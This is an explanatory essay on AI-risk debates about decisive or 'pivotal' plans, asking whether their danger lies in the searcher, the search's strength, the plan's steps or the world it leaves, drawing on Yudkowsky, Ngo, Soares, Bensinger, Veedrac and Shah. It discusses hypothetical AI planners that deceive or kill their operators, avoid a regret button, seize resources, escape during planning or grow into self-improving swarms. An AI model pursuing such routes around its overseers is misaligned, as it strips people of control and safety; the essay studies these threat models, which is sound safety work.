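# Whether the Danger of a Decisive Plan Lies in How It Is Found or in What It Does

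## What a decisive plan is and where its danger might lie

A decisive plan is one strong enough to change the world's strategic situation, for instance by making sure that nobody can build a catastrophic AI. People who study the risks of advanced AI have long argued about such plans. Some think a decisive plan is dangerous whoever or whatever works it out, whether a team of people, a computer program, or a mindless device that happens to print the right instructions. Others think the danger depends on the process that finds the plan, and that engineers can make that process safe.

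In this debate, a plan is a sequence of actions that, if carried out, pushes the world toward some chosen state, called the plan's outcome. This definition is close to one in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but Bensinger uses the word only for sequences that reach a sufficiently hard-to-reach state. Bensinger also counts thoughts and written text as actions, so a system that only prints words is still acting.

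A search is any process that picks one plan out of many by some standard. A chess program searches when it compares lines of play, and a committee searches when it rejects nine designs and keeps the tenth. A search does not need a mind to run it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, prefers the phrase "optimization process" to "optimizer", partly to include natural selection. Replying to a reader in *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) also defends the phrase on the grounds that no single person or crew produces a nuclear power plant, which takes an economy and a history of science.

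### The scenario behind the dispute

In 2021 Yudkowsky described a situation that he thinks makes a decisive plan necessary. Suppose somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason across all the fields people can, and anyone who scales it up far enough without solving its safety problems destroys the world. In the best case, he thought, only a few groups would have the technology for three months to two years, and they could all still agree to hold back. After that, too many groups would have it. So somebody has to use the early AI within that period to do something that stops the later builders. Yudkowsky knows of no way to do this without the AI; if there were one, people could do it today. He calls such an act a pivotal act, and says it has to "flip the gameboard".

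Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that milder measures fail. If all the leading groups hold back, they only delay the danger, because chips and algorithms keep improving and progressively weaker groups can reach the same capability. Building a weak system doesn't help either. He compares it to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

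Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is melting all the world's GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. The AI would design self-replicating, molecular-scale machines that spread through the open air and melt only those chips. Yudkowsky says he does not intend to do this. Machines that have to search the whole open world would be needlessly hard to align, that is, to get to do what their builders want without also doing something terrible. He has another act in mind that he thinks is easier to align, but he does not disclose it because it is also politically unthinkable. He uses the GPU example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act needs, and in *AGI Ruin* he calls it a "mild overestimate" of what somebody would have to do.

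A decisive plan need not destroy anything. In another example from the same circle, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, giving them decades or centuries to work on alignment while little time passes for everyone else. A machine that only certifies mathematical theorems would probably not qualify, since the other builders could carry on as before. A plan that changes the strategic situation is decisive even if it ends in disaster, though alignment researchers now mostly reserve the term "pivotal act" for the good cases.

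Many people who worry about AI reject the scenario. *Pivotal act intentions* argues that the case for having one team forcibly shut down all the others is flawed, that the idea harms institutions that endorse it, and that successful AI laboratories do not seem to endorse it. These are objections to wanting a decisive plan. But such a plan could still appeal to a government or company that had never heard of Yudkowsky, and the objections do not settle where the danger would come from if somebody computed one.

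### How much a search selects

Searches differ in how far they narrow things down. Imagine a drawer that holds 1,024 written plans, and a reader who goes through them all and takes out the best one. It takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 down to one, so the reader has selected with a strength of ten bits, one bit for each halving. In general, if a random draw would do at least as well with probability *p*, then

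selection strength in bits = log₂(1/*p*).

The measure comes from *Optimization*. It takes the share of all possible results that the searcher would rank at least as high as the one achieved, and converts it to bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of its inverse. Twenty bits is enough to hit a one-in-a-million target (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A month later, Yudkowsky applied the same idea to plans in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where he asks how improbably good a plan is compared with all possible plans.

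The number is meaningless without specifying the distribution that the random draw comes from. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, assumes a default distribution, which describes what one would expect to happen if nobody acted or if one took some standard action. For plans, the corresponding notion is the base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan a search could draw before any selection. For example, "phone a plumber" would be an extremely improbable find among random strings of letters, but it is worth only about one bit when the draw is from what people with a burst pipe usually think of.

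Bits also don't measure effort. One reader of the 2008 essays correctly complained that, by this measure, the best method is usually to check every option in turn. More important here, bits don't measure what the search selected for, so a search for the cheapest plan and a search for the kindest one can both score ten bits.

### Why plans for different goals share steps

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some steps, such as gaining resources and removing obstacles, help with almost any ambitious goal. Money, for example, helps with both buying a house and overthrowing a government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis, which is about agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) starts with survival. In many situations, an agent whose goal lies some way in the future can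 do more for that goal if it is still running later, so it has a reason to keep itself running even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

Bensinger applies the thesis to plans rather than agents. A plan for some very hard technical feat is more likely to work if it includes steps that gather as many resources as possible and eliminate threats. Human bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are also potential threats because they might build a rival AI. So a plan can include steps that kill people because those steps make it more likely to succeed, even if whatever wrote it doesn't hate people.

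How much follows from this is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that Bostrom's statement combines two claims: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences do not establish it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He thinks the idea may have rather little predictive value in general, but more for agents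 with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A decisive plan could easily put its owner in that position.

Thorstad's gap still exists for plans, but in a different place. A written plan has no scruples that could hold it back, but something like scruples may have influenced earlier which plans the search was likely to produce.

### Four places the danger could be

Writers on both sides tend to say "the danger is in X" without separating the candidates for X. Yudkowsky himself, in 2021, put it at one point in a search being strong and effective at all, and at another in the work somebody is trying to do. Those are different places. There are at least four, and the GPU example shows how they come apart:

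- The kind of system that searches. An AI with long-range aims of its own might slip something into the GPU plan that serves those aims. A system with no such aims would have no reason to.
- How strongly and how widely it searches. A planner that ranges over all of physics, biology and human behaviour may turn up a route that begins with deceiving its operators. A planner that can only consider the chemistry of chips will not find that route, whatever its motives.
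- The steps the plan contains. Releasing self-replicating machines into the open air is hazardous even if a committee of saints thought of it, since one design error could have them consuming something other than chips.
- The state of the world the plan leaves. Suppose every step goes perfectly. The world has lost everything that ran on GPUs, and whoever controls the machines has a hold over everyone else.

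We can find out which of these matters in a given case by keeping the goal fixed, changing who or what computes the plan, and checking whether the danger changes. We can call this the substitution test. For example, the goal might be that nobody can build a catastrophic AI for twenty years. First an AI with its own aims computes the plan, then a program that has no aims and only prints text, then ten thousand human engineers. We could also substitute an outcome pump, an imagined mindless device that makes a chosen outcome happen by whatever route is available. If the danger stays the same through every substitution, it must be in the plan's steps or in the final state. If it falls sharply when the engineers take over, the searcher or its search method matters.

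Yudkowsky made one such substitution in *Optimization* (2008). He wrote that if an AI outputs a sequence of actions that hacks into the internet, builds molecular nanotechnology and wipes out humanity, we are dead even if we call the AI merely mechanical and "not really intelligent".

He is right about that, but it settles less than it might seem to. Everyone in the debate can accept that a written plan, carried out in the same way in the same circumstances, has the same effects whoever wrote it. But changing the searcher will usually change the plan, because most goals can be reached in many ways and different searches will find different ones.

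In a made-up example, eight of the 1,024 plans in the drawer would reach the goal, six of them by way of a catastrophe. A search that is equally likely to stop at any of the eight selects with a strength of seven bits and ends in catastrophe three times out of four. That share is the harm rate given success, which is the fraction of the goal-reaching plans a search would produce that do catastrophic harm. A second search has the same goal and the same eight plans that reach it, but each harmful plan starts out a tenth as likely as each harmless one. Its harm rate is about 23 percent (0.6 divided by 2.6). So somebody can accept everything about the effects of a written plan and still think it matters a great deal where the plan came from.

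The real dispute is over which plans each kind of search tends to produce, as Bensinger's version of the argument makes fairly clear. He imagines drawing a plan at random from everything anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would succeed at some superhumanly ambitious feat of technology. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. He allows that some successful plans are harmless, and that neither a random draw nor a civilisation of human geniuses is a particularly good model of the systems that machine learning produces. But he worries that people trust plans because the plans they know are weak or come from human brains, while AI systems lack human psychology and won't stay weak. He says a safe searcher would have to draw from a much narrower range of plans that still includes one good enough to save the world, and he doesn't think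 anyone knows how to build such a searcher.

### Who disagrees, and what hangs on it

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, sides with Yudkowsky and Bensinger, arguing that some results are dangerous however anyone finds them. The people who answer them hold different positions. Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, would divide the work among many bounded services. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tools that advise people and leave every action to them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2021, thinks training could produce systems that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic.

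A laboratory that wants help with a very large problem has to bet on one of these views, because each calls for a different response. If the danger comes from the kind of searcher, the laboratory should build systems without aims of their own, and can then ask them for quite ambitious plans. If it comes from the strength and breadth of the search, the laboratory should cap both and accept weaker plans. If it comes from the plan's steps, the laboratory needs reviewers who can understand a plan well enough to reject it, which gets hard when no human could have found the plan. And if it comes from the world the plan leaves behind, no change to the machine will help, and the decision belongs to whoever has the authority to forbid the plan.

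## The argument that the danger is in the work, whatever does it

Yudkowsky traces part of his view to an unpublished time-travel story he wrote in 2002 and 2003. The story's universe had to be consistent, so events inside a time loop had to lead back to exactly the conditions that started it. The people who had built the time machine ended up dead, though no one planned their deaths, because if they had lived they would have stopped the traveller from going back or closed the loop too early. Yudkowsky already knew of two powerful kinds of optimization, human intelligence and evolution, but he says he understood the general idea only after working through the time loop as a third.

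### The outcome pump

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), turned the idea into a pocket device, the outcome pump. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless some specified thing happens. If the owner tells it to keep resetting until a coin lands heads, and then flips the coin, the owner sees heads. The owner can also give different outcomes different chances of a reset. If heads causes a reset 99 percent of the time and tails 1 percent of the time, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. In general (with ∝ meaning "is proportional to"),

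final probability of an outcome ∝ ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability).

Suppose the pump's user is in a wheelchair and has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph of her, has the pump's scanners match it to her body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body high into the air and away from the building.

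The pump also has a regret button, and pressing it makes a reset nearly certain. The button should guard against futures that upset the user enough to press it, but it also favours futures in which the user never gets the chance. For example, a burning beam might fall and kill the user as they reach for the button. The pump has no goals of its own, including surviving or harming the user, but a future in which nobody can press the button is more likely to escape a reset. This is the logic of instrumental convergence.

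Adding rules doesn't help much. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that the list of exceptions would never end, because the user also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind, the family dog and much else, and can't know in advance which of these a given plan will damage. People overlook this problem because they would never think of blowing up the building.

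He also gives a real example. Some early biologists expected that if selection favoured small populations, animals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the animals evolved into cannibals that ate immature females in particular. Selection has no mind either, but it produced a way to keep populations small that the biologists hadn't thought of.

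Some readers later took the essay to mean that a superintelligent AI couldn't understand human values. Yudkowsky rejects that reading in a note from May 2024. His point is about how much information human values contain, and so how much information builders would have to get into an AI's goals.

The pump's behaviour depends a lot on its settings, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the pump there is one chance in a hundred that a firefighter carries the mother to safety, and one in a million that an explosion throws her much farther. If the pump keeps every future in which she gets at least thirty metres away, and resets the rest, a rescue stays 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. If the pump instead favours distance so steeply that it keeps one in a billion of the rescue futures and one in a thousand of the explosions, the explosion becomes a hundred times as likely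 as the rescue. The selection strength is under seven bits with the first setting and about twenty with the second.

These are physical chances, not a bystander's guesses, and if no firefighter is nearby, a rescue could be as unlikely as an explosion. Still, the same mindless machine can be fairly safe or lethal, depending on how hard its owner pushes it and what was likely to happen anyway.

### From the pump to the paperclip machine

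In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky debated these ideas in a chat channel, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. Yudkowsky has asked people not to call anything he said there his main argument, since he was answering Ngo's particular doubts. Ngo questioned, for example, what counts as a search, pointing out that a person can write a good poem while looking only a few words ahead. Yudkowsky replied that planning is just one way to succeed at search, and that a strong enough search is dangerous in itself, whatever the details of the planning.

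To illustrate this argument, Yudkowsky used to ask people to imagine replacing a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, with a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine may well emit the instructions for building them. It doesn't have to know what a programmer is. Yudkowsky says the danger is "in the territory itself", meaning in the world and not only in some mind's strange map of it.

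A real AI would be weaker than the time machine, which could pick the winning numbers in a fair lottery. But Yudkowsky thinks a strong general superintelligence would at least find any strategy that a human can spot. So asking how the time machine would get its paperclips gives a minimum for what such an AI could do. He hoped this exercise would stop people from imagining superintelligences that overlook the obvious, but says it mostly didn't work.

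Ngo then suggested a system that makes better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what standard it would use to pick the plans. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or people read them and retype them into an email. He has a point about retyping, because copying a plan unchanged doesn't change its effects. Whether people who understood the plan could refuse it is a separate question.

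Ngo tried once more, pointing out that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, recognises objects without pursuing any outcome. He asked why a planning system couldn't likewise be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces. "Consequentialist" here describes something that selects actions by what they lead to, and is unrelated to the term in moral philosophy. A cat is a small consequentialist in this sense, because it catches the mouse even when the mouse starts somewhere else.

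Yudkowsky said that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water", because even a system built exactly as requested would still produce plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He argued that a plan is a path through time toward some result, so the work is consequentialist even if a material process with no thoughts does it. Plans that didn't lead to preferred outcomes would be no more useful than random movements.

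This is hard to dispute as a definition, but it doesn't by itself show that plans are dangerous, since a recipe for soup is also a path through time to a preferred outcome. Soares, summing up afterwards, gave a reason to worry about strong plans in particular. He imagined a plan for a start-up that makes its founder rich almost every time anyone tries it, whatever goes wrong. To be that reliable, the plan must include ways of noticing obstacles and getting around them, such as superhumanly good methods for finding a competitor's psychological weak points. Soares thinks that nearly any plan able to force history into a narrow range of outcomes will have such mechanisms, and that they could serve any goal.

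People who want to stop or redirect the plan are obstacles too. So, Soares says, builders are asking for something very unnatural, a plan that gets around every kind of interference except theirs. He says they won't get this without deliberate effort, though he doesn't call it impossible. How unnatural it is probably depends on the task. A vaccination plan can include ways to cope with broken refrigerators and flooded roads without including ways to get around a health minister who cancels it. It is much less clear that a plan to stop every rival AI project could leave out ways to get around human opposition, because that opposition is most of what it has to overcome.

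### A harmless text model asked for paperclips

The time machine is physically impossible, so a sceptic could accept everything said about it and still trust a modest AI. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay by a writer who goes by Veedrac, starts from a text predictor that seems about as safe as anyone could ask for. It has excellent intuition, but it has no wants, keeps no memory between uses, and can manage the equivalent of about ten seconds of coherent human thought at a time. It also has no information about the date or its user.

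A user asks a model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and then runs all of that code. The model only had to recognise that language models can write simple programs and that a helpful expert would know to use one, so no hidden motive is needed to explain what it did.

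In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. If the user had run it, Veedrac writes, the program might have crashed or ordered a ridiculous number of paperclips. Or one of the many copies of the model might have detected that the others were badly coordinated and written code to organise them. The system might then have grown into a self-improving swarm, even though the underlying model was no smarter than before.

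If the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling another model. If the user will only take advice about a paperclip factory, the model helps to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, creating a machine that could kill everyone if somebody sent it the wrong string of bits. If the user asks only for help with ordinary technology, the model makes computers much better, and somebody else uses them to build a lethal AI. In the last two cases, every step may go as the user intended, and the danger is in the state of the world afterwards.

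Veedrac calls the common cause optimality. Being extremely good at general tasks puts dangerous things within reach, and agents are just the most convenient way to use them. Veedrac presents this as close to Yudkowsky's argument but with less emphasis on search, which happens only during the model's training and in the programs it later writes.

The swarm is a story that depends on a long run of lucky steps, which Veedrac describes but doesn't show to be likely. Veedrac also admits that the program would be much harder not to run if an intelligent agent were working to get the user to run it, and that people can more easily hold back from optimizing the wrong things when there is no agent. So the kind of searcher does affect safety. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* objected that the essay treats agency and optimization power as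 independent, which the commenter thought clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. Veedrac's program partly supports the objection, since it becomes really dangerous only as it turns into something like an agent.

### The planner that only solves imagined problems

Ngo's most careful attempt to find a safer searcher was a planner that takes a goal and a hypothetical situation supplied by its builders, and returns a plan for getting from that situation to the goal. The planner reasons about consequences, since its plan would work if somebody used it in that situation, but Ngo felt this differed from an agent trying to achieve goals in its actual situation.

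In the transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky grants that the planner can be described coherently and that it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He gives two reasons why danger would remain. Training for such a planner might not produce one, just as natural selection rewarded animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that explicitly care about doing so. Also, a plan that would kill or corrupt its operators in the imagined situation might do the same to the real ones.

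Yudkowsky then asks what happens if somebody describes the real world to the planner as its imagined situation. The planner is now as dangerous as the agent Ngo was contrasting it with, though nothing inside it has changed and it hasn't begun to care about anything. He concludes that the danger came from the structure of planning, not from caring about the real world.

Soares pointed out that some listeners would still see a difference between the planner, which only describes plans, and an agent, which carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that they differ, but said that one line of code outside the planner would be enough to have its plans carried out. His argument works against anyone who thinks the planner is safe because it has a gentle character. It works less well against someone who wants to keep the planner away from real problems and real controls, because a person has to write that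 line and a laboratory can have rules about who may write it. Locking a loaded gun in a safe is useful for a similar reason, even though someone only has to open the safe to use the gun. The comparison fails if the planner is clever enough to get someone to give it access to those controls.

Ngo thought a plan has a part that cooperates with the people carrying it out and a part that works against them. Although nobody could separate the two cleanly, he thought training might make a plan safer by making the cooperative part much larger, for instance by letting only the broad outlines of the plan through. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion and keeping only the good parts. For the time machine, making paperclips and deceiving the people standing next to it are the same kind of action, because both are outputs that end in paperclips.

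Ngo asked whether training could produce a system only somewhat beyond human ability that spends 99 percent of its time on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1 percent of its time on how to kill the operators is lethal. He said the share has to be so small that the system never finishes a thought about killing them.

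He is right that a percentage of effort is a poor measure of safety. One complete idea for killing the operators may take very little time, and 1 percent of a huge amount of thinking is still a huge amount. But Ngo can instead ask how often the finished plan contains a step that harms the operators. That is close to asking how often successful plans cause harm, and different training could change that rate.

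Yudkowsky doesn't deny this. When Ngo summarised him as saying that no training regime gives the 99-to-1 split, Yudkowsky narrowed the claim to the training regimes that people will come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroys the world. He compares this to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Such a system is possible in principle, but anyone who trains a system to drive red cars will almost certainly get one that can drive blue cars too.

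Ngo wondered whether the builders could measure the problem by comparing how much reward an AI that designs nanotechnology gains from learning to model people with how much it gains from getting better at nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that humans gained the ability to build nuclear power plants as a side effect of evolving to chip stone axes and outwit each other, without ever getting an evolutionary benefit from the plants themselves. Ngo thought humans were a special case, because so little knowledge passes through the genes that every generation must relearn almost everything, which favours very general learners. Nobody trains AI systems under that restriction. They did not resolve the disagreement, and a thought experiment about time machines cannot settle it because it is about how AI systems learn.

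### Strong search and dangerous work

Yudkowsky claims both that strong search is dangerous and that the work itself is, but strong search and dangerous work can occur separately. A chess engine searches very strongly, but its moves affect only the game. Yudkowsky allows that a machine that only proves theorems could also be much easier to make safe. A government that orders an all-out nuclear attack carries out a catastrophic plan with almost no search, because officers wrote the plan years earlier.

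Yudkowsky also connects the two claims by saying that the danger is in how hard the system has to work to come up with the plan. His example is a one-line program that prints a message telling Ngo to go and save the world. The program produces a high-level plan in perfect safety, but the plan is useless. If some other short plan really would save the world, Yudkowsky asks why nobody had already thought of it. He expects the answer to be that finding it required understanding many complicated things and steering through them accurately. So when a plan is both decisive and hard to find, the dangerous task requires the strong search, and it matters less which of the two is considered the source of the danger.

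But how hard a plan is to find depends on the base distribution, and a good engineering team starts much closer to the plan than a random draw does. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the engineers' knowledge had to come from somewhere, and that an AI's comes from training, which is also a strong search. Still, training selected for something else, such as predicting text or pleasing a user, and that could make harmful plans either more or less likely to come up.

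### Whether the kind of search drops out

Yudkowsky's examples show that a system can be dangerous without having a mind, so its being "just a program" is no reason to feel safe. The outcome pump kills its owner without thinking, and Veedrac's model writes a risky program without wanting anything.

The stronger claim, that the kind of search makes no difference, doesn't follow. The time machine is one particular kind of search, a maximizer with no limit, because it emits whatever leads to *more* paperclips. Suppose the request is instead for ten thousand paperclips by Friday. Killing the programmers could be part of a successful plan, but ordering ten boxes of a thousand from a stationery shop would also succeed. These facts about the world don't determine which plan a given search will return.

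A reader commenting on the published dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky distinguished two ideas that the paperclip machine combines. The reader used "outcome pump" for anything that, judged from outside, reliably achieves outcomes, and "consequentialist" for something built to consider outcomes and choose among them itself. Yudkowsky answered that people should forget about consequentialists for now and talk only about powerful outcome pumps. "Understand the work before understanding the engines," he wrote, because he thinks the notion of work already contains nearly every key idea.

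But he added an exception for the common objection that some human once did a certain kind of work and nothing terrible happened. In that case, he says, one has to look at the human engine and its circumstances to see why it took such a narrow route, and one shouldn't expect more general outcome pumps to take the same route. He therefore accepts that an engine can make the difference, but he doubts that anyone will build an AI that shares the helpful peculiarities of the human one.

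Another commenter there pointed out a danger that doesn't depend on the finished plan's contents. Someone who asks an AI for a nanotechnology plan has to worry both that the plan is a booby trap and that the AI will break out and take over while it is still working on the plan. Only the first worry applies to a sheet of paper that happens to have the right instructions on it. Replacing a searcher that can act during the search with one that can't therefore removes a risk, even if both would have produced the same plan.

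### Shah's restatement

In November 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drafted a summary of the debate for the Alignment Newsletter and asked both sides to check it. In the draft, Yudkowsky's reply about systems that state plans without carrying them out was that "it is the plan itself that is risky". If the AI plans for a goal that people didn't intend, and they don't understand the plan, following it can still cause extinction. The draft's next sentence instead attributed the danger to the "misaligned optimization" that produced the plan, even if no agent wanted the goal. A better-aimed search for an equally strong plan would help if the problem is misaligned optimization, but may not help if the problem is the plan itself.

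In his exchange with Shah, Yudkowsky didn't accept the restatement, but he objected to other parts of it. He denied that leaving execution to people is a significant improvement when the plans are strong enough to save the world, and said that an AI whose plans are too weak for that might as well be a rock. He also thought the remark about there being no agent was confused, and said he would rather drop the word "agent". Elsewhere in the draft, he insisted that AI systems able to do better alignment research than people are dangerous because of the "lethally powerful work" they do, not because they do it in a particular way.

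Shah agrees with Yudkowsky that reasoning about consequences is a major source of danger, that high-impact plans need it, and that people will end up building systems that do it. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky for three reasons. First, measures such as having an AI state plans without executing them don't solve the problem, but he thinks they raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal, perhaps far enough for people to carry out a pivotal act first. Second, he finds such reasoning frightening only when it is aimed at a bad goal, and he thinks there is a real chance it will be aimed at a good enough one without much special effort. Third, he expects some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

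The second reason bears most directly on the paperclip machine, whose goal is bad by design. Soares argues that a strong plan could have any target, which doesn't answer the second reason because it leaves open how often training will produce a decent target. Shah put more weight on whether fairly narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans. He expects the shallow rules of thumb in AI systems to deepen gradually into the kind of planning that worries Yudkowsky, and he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change. If the change is gradual, people will be able to study many moderately strong planners before anyone has one that can produce a decisive plan.

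## Whether most plans that would succeed are harmful

Soares claimed that nearly any plan able to force history into a narrow range of outcomes will have ways around the people who try to stop it. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger makes a related claim that is almost a statement of probability. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all those anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some goal if carried out. His example of a goal is fast whole-brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software and running the copy faster than the original. He says that pressing a button to carry out such a plan would very probably kill all humans.

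He gives three reasons. The first is that emulation is so hard that success usually takes a lot of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. This reason is weak on its own, since many countries with nuclear reactors could build bombs and haven't. The other two come from instrumental convergence: a plan works better if it gathers resources, and it works better if it removes threats. Human beings are both a resource and a threat, so the argument depends on these two reasons to explain why carrying out the plan would mean using the new abilities against people.

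One reader objected that a hunter-gatherer might reason the same way about airlines or microchips, and conclude that nobody could organize so much work without enslaving half of society. Bensinger replied that his argument isn't a failure of imagination. He thinks people could build brain emulation in many ways with good results. He worries about strong nonhuman optimization because he expects it to behave like maximization in practice, and maximizing something that leaves out what people value is dangerous.

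In this reply, Bensinger concedes that success at the task doesn't by itself make a plan deadly. To extend his argument from random plans to AI, he therefore needs a separate premise, that current machine learning is on track to produce things more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of John von Neumanns (the mathematician). He says developers are building general search processes, not friendly humans in silicon. Training on human writing doesn't reassure him, since a system can model people without being like a person, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. He thinks human plans are comparatively safe because of complicated machinery in the brain that nobody knows how to copy.

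Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, gives a partly fictional account of a conversation with John Wentworth, who makes a similar argument. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans to cure cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He says that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and building something that steers toward outcomes, because that is a simple and effective way to get hard things done. He argues that most of them also acquire the resources in ways that are bad for people, because describing what people value takes many more bits than describing something that steers toward outcomes.

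Wentworth thinks the hard part is choosing a plan, which nobody in this scenario has done yet. He thinks people are badly wrong to imagine that if they asked an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a hundred plans, about half would be reasonable. Ngo replied that the same argument plainly fails for winning a chess game, so a lot depends on how hard the task is.

### The harm rate given success

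Both arguments are about the harm rate given success, which for any stated base distribution is

P(harm | success) = P(harm and success) / P(success).

It helps to write this in odds:

odds of harm among successful plans = odds of harm among all plans × P(success | harmful plan) / P(success | harmless plan).

The odds on the right depend on where the plans come from. The ratio is how often harmful plans work divided by how often harmless ones do. Instrumental convergence is relevant to this ratio, which is above one if seizing resources and removing opponents helps plans succeed.

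Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful plans for brain emulation are 20 times as likely to succeed as harmless ones. Suppose also that harmful plans start out 50 times as common as harmless ones in a draw weighted by length, but that among the plans human engineering teams would write, there is one harmful plan for every thousand harmless ones.

| Where the plans come from | Harmful to harmless, all plans | Harmful to harmless, successful plans | Harm rate given success |
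|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw weighted by length | 50 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Plans human teams would write | 1 to 1,000 | 20 to 1,000 | 2% |

The goal and the advantage of behaving badly are the same in both rows. Bensinger could be right about a randomly drawn plan, and the head of an engineering team could still be right to trust her own staff. The claim "most successful plans are harmful" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the distribution the plans are drawn from.

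The engineers' low harm rate depends on the goal. If a harder goal made harmful plans 20,000 times as likely to succeed as harmless ones, the odds for human teams would become 20 to 1, and their harm rate would rise from 2 percent to 95 percent. The teams would be no more reckless than before, but almost all their harmless plans would fail. This may be the best argument for worrying about decisive plans in particular, because if the goal is to stop everyone else from doing something, a plan that overpowers them could be far more likely to succeed than one that doesn't.

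The ratio can also fall below one. A reader of Bensinger's essay pointed out that an AI won't include overpowering humanity in its plan if it doesn't believe it can, or if the downsides of trying are too great. Bensinger's random draw hides this consideration because it includes only plans that would succeed, which excludes every failed attempt to seize power. A real planner has to estimate its chances without knowing which plans would succeed, and when an attempted takeover would probably fail and get the planner shut down, a more modest plan is the better choice. This consideration matters less as the planner becomes more capable.

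### What weighting by length does

Bensinger doesn't give a formula for his weighting. The usual choice halves a plan's weight for every extra bit of length:

weight of a plan ∝ 2^(−length in bits).

This penalises detail heavily. A plan that is ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight, and ten bits is little more than one typed character takes up in an ordinary file. If a page of safeguards takes 2,000 bits, adding it divides the plan's weight by a number with about six hundred digits, which is far larger than the invented ratio of 50 to 1.

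So the draw favours the shortest successful plans, and Soares explains in a comment on Raemon's dialogue why these tend to involve an optimizer. The world is large and chaotic, so a complete plan for a research programme would have to specify what to do after every possible result. With ten possible results per experiment and twenty experiments in a row, that is 10²⁰ branches. A chess program can't print all its moves before the game starts for the same reason. Writing "build something that can reason, and let it respond to what actually happens" avoids listing every branch, and Soares describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans.

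An ambitious plan can hardly be shorter than "build a strong optimizer, point it at the goal and let it run." Any instructions that would make the optimizer care about people make the plan longer, and Wentworth thinks they make it much longer.

Soares concludes that asking an oracle for a really hard plan has only four possible outcomes. The oracle can find no plan, run out of time and memory, return a plan that includes running a reasoner, or require new observations at each step and return one inscrutable action at a time. The first two are useless, and in the other two someone still has to align whatever does the reasoning. He grants that very fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer, but he knows of no pivotal act that looks that easy.

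This explains well what a length-weighted draw would produce, but it also shows how odd such a draw is. Engineering firms don't reward their staff for shortening a plan by leaving out the safety chapter. Human planners do compress their plans, often by writing "the site manager will decide", but then they rely on a person who already cares whether people die. Bensinger could fairly answer that a site manager can't invent brain emulation, and that a plan for a superhuman task will need a superhuman reasoner.

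### Picking the good plans out of a bad draw

Even if nearly every successful plan is harmful, somebody might still find a rare harmless one. In the discussion under Raemon's dialogue, a commenter argued that it makes little difference whether good plans are 1 percent of the total or one in ten billion. Finding a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection in the first case and 33 in the second, which isn't a big gap. Anyone who can tell good plans from bad could train a model to imitate those judgments, then train a planner to produce plans that the model rates highly.

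Another commenter doubted this, estimating that if judging a plan takes ten hours of thought, finding the first good example would take about 100,000 years. If one plan in ten billion is good, the wait would be closer to eleven million years. The first commenter replied that nobody has to wait for a fully good plan, because people can say which of two bad plans is better. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing pairs of attempts. The first commenter also admitted that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and guessed that the true requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000.

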